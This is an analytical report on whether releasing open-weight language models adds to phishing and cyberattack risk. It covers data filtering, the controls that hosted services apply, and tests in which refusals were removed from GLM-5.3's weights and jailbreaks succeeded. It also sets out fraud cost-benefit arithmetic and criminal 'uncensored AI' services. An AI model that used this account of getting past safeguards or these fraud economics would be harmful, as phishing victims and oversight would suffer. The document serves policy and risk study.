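None of the experiments described here tried to filter out phishing, so the contrast with biology is an inference from how the two kinds of ability are learned. The inference is fairly safe, but filtering may not work equally well across all of biology. Casper and colleagues say that it seems to work for whole fields of science and less well for niche topics within them. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

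### Would removing accounts of scams help at all?

Filtering the training data might help a little. A filter could catch many fraud manuals, collections of scam scripts and step-by-step accounts of particular swindles, because such documents are identifiable. A model trained without them would probably learn fewer tricks, and a novice who asked it to plan a fraud might get a poorer plan. The phishing email itself would hardly change, because the model would still learn to write from the rest of the data.

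The closest evidence comes from models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested several and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which require no particular facts. By that reasoning, filtering wouldn't work for phishing, because the willingness to help is a propensity and writing the emails takes a general skill rather than precise knowledge.

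*Alignment Pretraining* found that models behaved better if their early training included extra text about AI systems behaving well, and that the difference persisted through later training. A developer could perhaps use this to make a model more reluctant to help with fraud. But the reluctance might not survive a fraudster's training, which, unlike the developer's later training, would be designed to remove it.

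### Would it make models worse at spotting scams?

Removing text about scams from a model's training data would probably make it worse at recognising them, although nobody has measured this for phishing. A model that had never read about advance-fee fraud would have less knowledge to draw on when a user pasted in a suspicious letter. In one study, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies, even after safety training. The researchers speculated that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Poorer scam detection would hurt people who use chatbots to check their email far more than fraudsters who can already recognise a scam.

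The developer of a closed model can get round this by offering two versions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one, and argues that the developer could train the missing material back in fairly cheaply. A bank's fraud team could then use the version trained on material about scams. A developer who releases a model for public download has to choose one version for everyone, including fraudsters.

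### Can a user supply what is missing?

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, then tested models on them with and without a paper's abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

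In biology this weakness is serious but limited, because the attacker has to find the right document first, and somebody who can find it may not need the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search it badly. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly on large models.

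A phishing email needs much less. The recipient's job, a colleague's name and an example of the company's usual notices fit into a few paragraphs. The automated systems in the click-rate experiments already collected personal details from the web and passed them to the model. Even if a filter had removed every description of how scammers persuade people, a fraudster could paste in a page of advice or an old scam email to copy.

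## What developers can no longer do once weights are public

When a fraudster pastes an old scam email into a hosted chatbot as an example to copy, the company running the chatbot can read it, block the reply and close the account. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer instead, no company sees the request.

### The controls a request meets

On a hosted service, a request for an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password goes through several controls. Before the fraudster types anything, the host can require an account and, for sensitive uses, evidence of the customer's identity. An input filter then reads the request and can block it before the main model replies. This filter is usually a classifier, an AI system trained to sort text into categories. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. If the model writes the email,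 an output filter checks it.

The remaining controls work more slowly. Monitoring and bans depend on patterns that emerge over many requests. When a new wording gets past all the controls, the host can retrain the filter or replace the model, and every customer gets the correction at once.

| Control | What it might catch | Does it remain when a stranger runs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | A customer who won't say who they are | No |
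| Input filter | A request that mentions the theft | No |
| Trained refusal | The same request, if the filter misses it | Yes, until someone changes the weights |
| Output filter | A finished email that imitates a bank | No |
| Monitoring | Two hundred similar emails from one account | No |
| Ban | That account's next request | No |
| Later correction | A wording that worked last month | Only if the stranger installs the new version |

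Suppose, with invented figures, that the input filter stops 80% of phishing requests, the model refuses 90% of the rest, and the output filter stops 70% of the resulting emails. The share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six requests in 1,000. Someone who ran the same model without the filters would get about 100 emails from those 1,000 requests, and close to 1,000 after removing the refusals.

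The multiplication assumes the controls fail independently, and they probably don't. A request worded like an ordinary password notice contains few signs of phishing for either a filter or the model to detect. This may be part of why Reuters got deceptive emails from all six chatbots it tested.

The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A company can add them to an open-weight model it hosts, but customers can avoid them by using the same weights elsewhere. In its summary of CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests, NIST (2026) cautions that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

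Developers have a few partial substitutes for monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, examining altered copies that people post publicly, and building a hidden signal into a model's output so that others can trace it. Users can remove this signal by changing the model, so a phishing email from a downloaded model may carry no trace of its origin. Tse and colleagues concede that these methods don't restore the view of misuse that developers lose.

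### One model in two forms

A host can keep users from using some of a model's skills without removing those skills from the model, as Anthropic did in 2026. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity safeguards around it, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5. In the tests described earlier, the two gave harmless replies at almost the same rate when the outer safeguards were off, as one would expect from a single model.

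Anthropic surrounds Fable 5 with access controls, monitoring and classifiers, in addition to its safety training. The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, stealing credentials | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
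| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, security awareness training | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic accepts that professionals do this every day, and that only the person's identity and authorisation separate it from a crime. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless because they are close to harmful ones. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

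A vetted user of Mythos 5 can get help that Fable 5's classifiers would block, although both models have the ability to give it in their weights. If someone published Fable 5's weights, the classifiers wouldn't be included, so anyone who downloaded the weights would have something close to Mythos 5 without being vetted.

These classifiers should block a phishing email that delivers malware, but Anthropic puts fraud and social engineering without malware outside their scope. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, though Anthropic doesn't specify which. The password email may or may not be within the first group's scope, since it contains no malware but is a way to steal credentials. So even on a carefully guarded service, the strongest cybersecurity filters may not cover an ordinary scam.

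### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai also restricted its strongest model, GLM-5.3, at first, but only briefly. It announced the model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai thought the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that verified users could apply for the most sensitive functions under a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai then widened access through its own service before releasing the weights.

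*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register for the models best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files.

In August, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is in the weights.

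Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so this isn't an entirely outside view. The delay gave partners with early access time to look for flaws in their own systems and repair them. But Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

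### Copies that nobody can recall

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. By early September, it showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. One team's machines may download the same files many times, so this isn't a count of people. But if there were that many copies and Z.ai persuaded the owners of 99.9% of them to delete the files, about 410 would remain, and any of them could be copied perfectly.

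If Z.ai took down the page and shut its own service, existing copies would still work. A developer that finds a model gives dangerous answers in some situation can publish a corrected version, but only people who want the correction will install it. A company using the model for customer service probably will, but a fraudster who benefits from the fault has no reason to.

Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it without knowing how the team did it. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post on GLM-5.3, that Anthropic spent about $4,400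 on computing to remove the model's refusals as a test, which would be $4.40 each if 1,000 users split it. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

The news outlet Transformer reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 altered models in July. The total is weak evidence of misuse, because some of those models may have hardly any users, and people also alter models for research or because ordinary refusals annoy them. Tse and colleagues want hosting platforms to share the work of reducing risk. A platform can remove an altered model, but that doesn't delete the copies people already have, which they can post elsewhere.

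Size is a more practical obstacle for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, so few people could run it at home. But anyone with enough money can rent that hardware, and phishing doesn't need a model that large.

### What outside tests of GLM-5.3 found

Anthropic assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders when announcing it five months earlier. On one test, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

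Fasano and colleagues also tried three simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts each. These worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, but this is weaker evidence about the two companies' safety training than it seems, because most of Claude's advantage here comes from being hosted. Two of the three methods require a kind of control that Anthropic's service doesn't give its customers, so only the one that worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.3 could be tried on Claude, which refused.

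After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". That description is fair because removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, though the model evidently had some safety training, given its original refusal rate.

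Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheaper alternative, and the assessment supports the case for keeping weights private. This is a reason to look for other evidence. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". But it also judged the model clearly weaker than the best American models, and about four months behind them on a combined measure. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on one of CAISI's tests, compared with 100% for the best US model, and 9.4% on another, compared with 44.4%.

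The two assessments are closer than they sound. CAISI gave credit for partial success and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly equal to a model it had announced four months before GLM-5.3's launch, while CAISI found that GLM-5.3 lagged the best US results by about four months.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is lenient, but it is reasonable for a downloaded model because its user can keep trying without losing an account.

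Z.ai's comparison is harder to interpret. In its model card, Z.ai reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. The comparison used 1,507 tasks and a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. Z.ai also labels Fable 5's results "w/ fallback", which suggests it tested the public service with safeguards on. CAISI tested the US models with safeguards off, so its results are a better guide to what the models can do.

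All these tests concern hacking, not phishing. A model that fails to write a browser exploit may still write excellent phishing emails, and skill at exploits doesn't guarantee skill at imitating a manager. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its own hacking tests.

### The case for releasing it anyway

Z.ai argues that attackers will have such tools in any case, so defenders need them too. When it announced the model, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai says it has used its models to find over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It has also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

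Much of this doesn't require public weights, because Z.ai could scan other people's code with a model it kept to itself. Hugging Face is a better example, because Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models declined to help. Defenders who have downloaded a model can't lose its help in the middle of an emergency because of a hosted provider's filter. A dangerous release is irreversible because the provider can't change or withdraw a model its customers already hold, but AISI mentions this permanence as an advantage too.

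Other supporters are less concerned with security than with who controls the technology. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Anthropic does.

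Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, but they object to what they consider lax safeguards. However, no known safeguard would have survived a determined attempt to remove it from published weights, so in practice a developer that took the objection seriously would have to keep the weights private or release a less capable model.

### How long the delay lasts

Access controls on the best closed models can still delay misuse if open models take a while to catch up. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

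The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has more of them. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the estimate compares models with one another and doesn't predict how either kind would do against a well-protected company.

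Later estimates have stayed in much the same range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 further behind than CAISI did. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot AI released its model in October and published the weights in November, so an ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users was available for download about five months after Mythos 5's release.

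A lag of a few months can give defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. There is no equivalent repair for an employee who trusts a message from a manager. The lag hardly matters for phishing emails anyway, because open-weight models could already write effective ones in 2025.

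### Testing as if the safeguards were gone

A developer can't withdraw published weights or rely on their refusals, so it makes sense to test before release what an altered version could do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, it measured altered copies as well as the version it planned to publish. Neither altered copy reached "High" capability, which gave OpenAI grounds to release the model even though somebody could later remove every safeguard.

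The logic is sound as long as the tester is at least as good as the attackers. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than nearly anyone who would download gpt-oss. But people who download a model have unlimited time and can use training methods that didn't exist when it came out.

GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add to a model's abilities. According to Z.ai's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Z.ai released it about two months after GLM-5.2, and the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. In the card, Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, although Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have greatly underestimated what its base model could become.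 A worst-case test has to allow for the few outsiders who could match Z.ai's resources.

Tse and colleagues apply the same principle in their framework of November 2026, which advises developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it. Developers can judge a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Testing only the released version gives a minimum for the worst case, and simulated tampering raises that minimum. Tse and colleagues say it also gives a tighter upper limit, but a cleverer attacker might still get more out of the model.

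The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only other people's defences can reduce the harm.

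Developers place a model in a zone by weighing where and how people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the damage. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula for combining these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each looks acceptable alone.

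Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but it is an odd example for the yellow zone because its weights were released without restrictions two weeks later. Staging gives a developer time to find a reason not to publish the weights, and gives defenders time to prepare. If the developer still publishes, the protections that kept the risk tolerable during the staged release disappear, and the model has to be safe enough for the green zone without them.

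The result of a worst-case test for phishing would be easy to predict. Almost any capable language model, including many that people downloaded long ago, will write a convincing phishing email once its refusals are removed. A developer that suspended releases because of this ability alone could never publish a model that was good at office work.

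## How much open-weight models add to the phishing threat

A worst-case test would show that an altered model can write phishing emails, but not how much extra phishing its release would cause. Fraudsters were copying templates and writing their own emails long before language models existed, and they can get closed models to write emails by hiding their purpose. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. If fraudsters would steal $10 million from a city's residents without a particular model and $10.1 million with it, the model adds $100,000 of harm, however convincing its emails are.

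The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on what fraudsters could use without it. If they had only templates and human writers, open-weight models would add a measurable risk, since emails written by small ones got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic emails in the Braunschweig experiment. The added risk is smaller if fraudsters can already mislead closed models into writing the emails. A new model that writes no better than the ones people have already downloaded adds almost nothing.

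### Six steps for judging the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps that an analysis of marginal risk should cover. They checked seven published studies of different harms against the steps and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's study of emails to British MPs was their example for spear phishing:

| Step | Question for phishing | Their verdict on Hazell's study |
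|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who attacks whom, and with what resources? | Clear: low-skilled attackers plan the fraud and leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm does phishing do without open models? | Partial: examples of successful attacks, but no estimate of the total harm |
| Existing defences | What already stops these emails? | Missing: little on how well email services and operating systems block them |
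| Evidence of added risk | Do open models get past those defences? | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Partial: some AI-based defences, but nothing on whether anyone needs them |
| Assumptions | What does the conclusion take for granted? | Missing: for example, whether writing was already cheap without AI |

Kapoor and colleagues say that a study with these gaps can still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the harm to society. That is fair to Hazell, who showed that models could write phishing emails cheaply but didn't send any.

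Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had some stake in the answer. But their framework doesn't always support release. Using it, they found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which let people with no photo-editing skill make fake sexual images of real people and had already led to documented harm.

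### Where in a campaign a missing refusal helps

A phishing campaign involves much more than writing. Suppose a fraudster wants to steal passwords from a company's employees and use them to take money:

| Step | With a template or a human writer | With a closed model | What an open model without refusals adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Slow research, or a bought list of addresses | Fast research, which models seldom refuse | Privacy, since no host sees the list |
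| Writing | A generic text, or a good one that takes minutes | A personal text, if the request looks honest | No need to disguise the request, and no account to lose |
| Sending | A believable address, a mail server and a fake website | The same | Very little |
| Passing email filters | Familiar templates are easier to catch | New wording for each recipient | Nothing, since the wording can be identical |
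| Using what is stolen | Logging in and moving money before anyone notices | Help that a model may refuse or a host may cut off | Possibly a lot, if the model is a capable agent |

Refusals may not stop a fraudster at the start of a campaign, since no model refused to research the recipients in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment. A model could refuse to write the emails, but a fraudster can disguise that request, so a closed service has a better chance of catching the fraudster by monitoring for large numbers of similar emails.

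The fraudster's purpose is harder to disguise at the last step, because breaking into someone's account and searching it looks more like a crime than writing a notice does. That makes it easier for a model to recognize and refuse the request, and for filters to catch it. Removing these safeguards could therefore help a criminal more at this step than during the writing. But the model must also be able to carry out long tasks, which is a different skill from writing a good email.

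### When cheaper writing makes more people worth targeting

A fraudster gains from replacing a template with an individual email when

extra chance of success × money gained from a success > extra cost of the email

In Braunschweig, 5.9% of employees with public profiles clicked on generic emails, 10.4% on model-written ones and 24.2% on the senior researcher's. Starting from these rates, we can assume that 2% of clicks lead to money, that a model's email costs 3 cents, and that a person who spends seven minutes on an email is paid $20 an hour, or $2.33 per email. A generic email costs nothing extra.

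A model's email then raises the chance of success by 0.045 × 0.02 = 0.0009, so it is worth sending to anyone who might lose more than $0.03 / 0.0009, or about $33. A hand-written email is more profitable than the template only for people who might lose more than about $640, and more profitable than the model's email only above about $830.

Now take a list of 100,000 people, with invented losses:

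| Possible loss | People | Best choice without a model | Best choice with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40,000 | Template | Template |
| $200 | 50,000 | Template | Model |
| $2,000 | 10,000 | Hand-written | Hand-written |

The model raises the number of people who get an individually written email from 10,000 to 60,000. The number of victims rises much less, from about 155 to about 200, because some people in the middle group would have fallen for the template anyway. The example assumes the fraudster can find somebody to spend nearly 1,200 hours writing to the richest group. A fraudster working alone would probably use the model for many people in that group too.

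So far it makes no difference whether the model is open or closed. Suppose a closed service bans an account after 200 of these emails and a replacement account costs $5. That adds 2.5 cents to each email and raises the break-even loss from $33 to about $61. The middle group is still well above that, so the fraudster sends the same emails, and an open model would save $1,250 without creating any extra victims. Bans would protect that group only if they raised the total cost above 18 cents an email, and for that a replacement account would have to cost about $30. An open model's marginal risk over a closed one therefore depends on how quickly hosts catch fraudsters and how expensive they make it to come back.

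The result is sensitive to the assumption that 2% of clicks lead to money. If only 0.2% did, the break-even loss for the model's emails would be about $330, and the middle group would go back to getting the template.

### Existing risk and existing defences

Phishing was a serious problem before models could write it, and human-written test emails still fool many employees. It is hard to say how much of today's fraud comes from models, let alone open-weight ones, because a victim who reports a stolen password cannot tell what wrote the email.

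Kapoor and colleagues cite email and operating-system filters as an existing defence that detects spear phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The experiments described earlier only partly support this. Email providers blocked a familiar scam until the researchers toned it down, but the Braunschweig filter missed almost all the emails it examined. Filters can also check a sender's address, history and links, and a university research team may look more trustworthy on these than a fraudster would. The Braunschweig result is still a reason not to rely on filters to catch individually written emails.

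Other defences don't depend on how well the email reads. A passkey, which replaces a password with a key stored on the user's device, works only on the genuine website, so an employee can't type it into a fake one. A rule that staff must confirm payment changes by calling a known number protects against well-written emails as well as clumsy ones. These measures make phishing easier to defend against than fake sexual images, which do harm as soon as someone shares them. But the measures take money and time, and many email users have no employer to set them up.

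### What criminals advertise

In August 2026, the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for a subscription AI service that would answer requests without moral or ethical restrictions. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, Markovic (2026) reports that the forum post offered plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website listed different plans at $22 to about $47. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this, and judged with low confidence that the service runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

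Sophos tested the cheapest plan by asking for simple malware, and the service supplied source code, which the researchers neither ran nor checked. The test shows that the service answers at least one openly criminal request, but not that the malware works, that the service writes good phishing emails or that anyone has used it in a crime. An advertisement also doesn't show how many customers a seller has.

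For the $22 price of the subscription, a fraudster who ran a model on rented hardware could generate over 700 emails at three cents each. Someone who subscribes is probably paying to avoid setting up a model or misleading a chatbot, unless they don't know that cheaper options exist.

Forum talk is weaker evidence than a working service. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes security consultant Jason Baker as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. An executive also told Axios that the model could help attackers personalise their attacks, but was referring to the choices they make after breaking into a system, not the wording of emails.

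### What investigators have observed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, has given the clearest public account of actual attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers in several sectors automating more of their work. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that others host.

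This evidence comes from real incidents, so it is much stronger than an advertisement. But it concerns automated break-ins, not phishing, and it doesn't separate open models from resold access to closed ones. If most of the attackers used resold access, the rise would be better evidence of weak account controls at closed services than of the effect of published weights. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools increased a typical attacker's speed, scale and persistence but added no new capability. Similarly, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency's annual review, judges that AI in general is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

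Misuse of closed models is better documented than misuse of open-weight models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network they had entered. Over the period, AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%.

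Anthropic interprets this as a move towards the later stages of attacks. That is plausible, but an 8.6% fall is hard to interpret without the share it fell from. The accounts also aren't a random sample, because the company chose cases it had enough detail to assess and can count only the people it caught. Some fraudsters may have moved their phishing to open models, where nobody would have seen it, or learned to make their requests look like office work. The figures show that criminals misuse a closed model with safeguards, but not whether they use open models more or less.

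A later Anthropic report describes more serious cases. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns* (Otto, 2026) lists several operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. These attackers evidently still found a closed model worth using, despite the risk of losing their accounts.

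### The dispute over near-frontier open models

People who consider open models a serious danger mainly cite what the models can do. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. De Gregorio (2025) had argued earlier, in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, that releasing weights magnifies the threat from malware and social engineering. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the release of GLM-5.2 made strong AI agents easier to misuse. Attackers previously had to use someone else's service, but now they could retrain an agent to accept any request and run it privately on eight data-centre processors. Saxe predicted a black market in access to such models.

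The service that Sophos found fits that prediction quite well, although Sophos linked it to Qwen, not GLM. But these arguments show that attackers have an opportunity, and Kapoor and colleagues' framework also requires evidence that attackers who use it cause more harm than they otherwise would. The NCSC's report provides some of that evidence for hacking. Attackers already faced few obstacles to phishing, so removing them should matter less.

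Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took the opposite side in early October 2026. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Claude Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He was disputing predictions such as that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals.

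A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed. By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted being nervous about it and not being an expert in the field. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

The lack of public evidence of harm after one month was weak evidence that the release was harmless, because victims may discover a break-in late and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that no rise in attacks had matched the record rate of software patches, but the NCSC has since said that the marked rise it describes began that same month. Even so, the NCSC describes familiar attacks that are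 faster and cheaper, which is much closer to the acceleration Lambert expected than to a disaster. Neither side was discussing phishing, so none of this settles the argument about it.

### Closed models as an alternative, and the benefit to defenders

Others object that keeping weights private wouldn't remove the threat. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards places with less oversight. The evidence comes mostly from cases of chip smuggling and of employees using forbidden chatbots at work, so it may not apply to people who send phishing emails. The illegal resellers described by the NCSC are a better example, since they give attackers access to closed services. Still, the host of a resold model can detect a reseller's customers and cut them off, which it can't do to people running a downloaded copy.

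Defenders gain from open models too. An email provider could run one on its own machines to look for scams without sending private messages to another company. The essay *When guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer, but its example, the attack on Hugging Face, is a single case that didn't involve phishing.

In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build specialised tools for both attack and defence. But the two sides may not benefit equally. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes do more harm. An attacker whose email fails can send another, but an automatic defence might wrongly block a hospital's email.

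Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh these benefits against the risks. The marginal risk for phishing is therefore not enough to decide whether a model should be released. A model that adds little phishing risk may still carry a much higher risk through its hacking skills, and a moderate phishing risk could be acceptable if the model did more good elsewhere.

### Assumptions that could fail

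The case for a low marginal risk depends on new models not writing much better phishing emails than existing ones. Models could still improve, since the senior researcher at Braunschweig got more than twice as many clicks as they did. In the cost example, a model that matched the researcher at three cents an email would make even the $20 group worth an individual message and raise the number of victims from about 200 to about 480. If such a model were open, fraudsters could use it without fear of a ban, but a closed one would have much the same effect unless its host caught them quickly.

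Falling prices could also matter. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. At today's click rates, emails to the $20 group would become worthwhile at just under two cents each. But the Braunschweig figure of three cents includes web searches, which may not get cheaper as fast as the writing does.

Judgments about marginal risk can also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low. They knew of no attackers who had succeeded with such models and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Two years later, open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and the NCSC says they are helping to make attacks cheaper.

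Open-weight models that can build exploits could make each phishing click worth more to an attacker. Lambert describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and phishing is a way to do that. With a working exploit, the attacker no longer needs the victim to type in a password. If that raised the share of profitable clicks from 2% to 20%, the break-even loss for a model's email would fall from $33 to about $3, even if the email were no better written. The advantage would last only until people installed a browser update that fixed the flaw.
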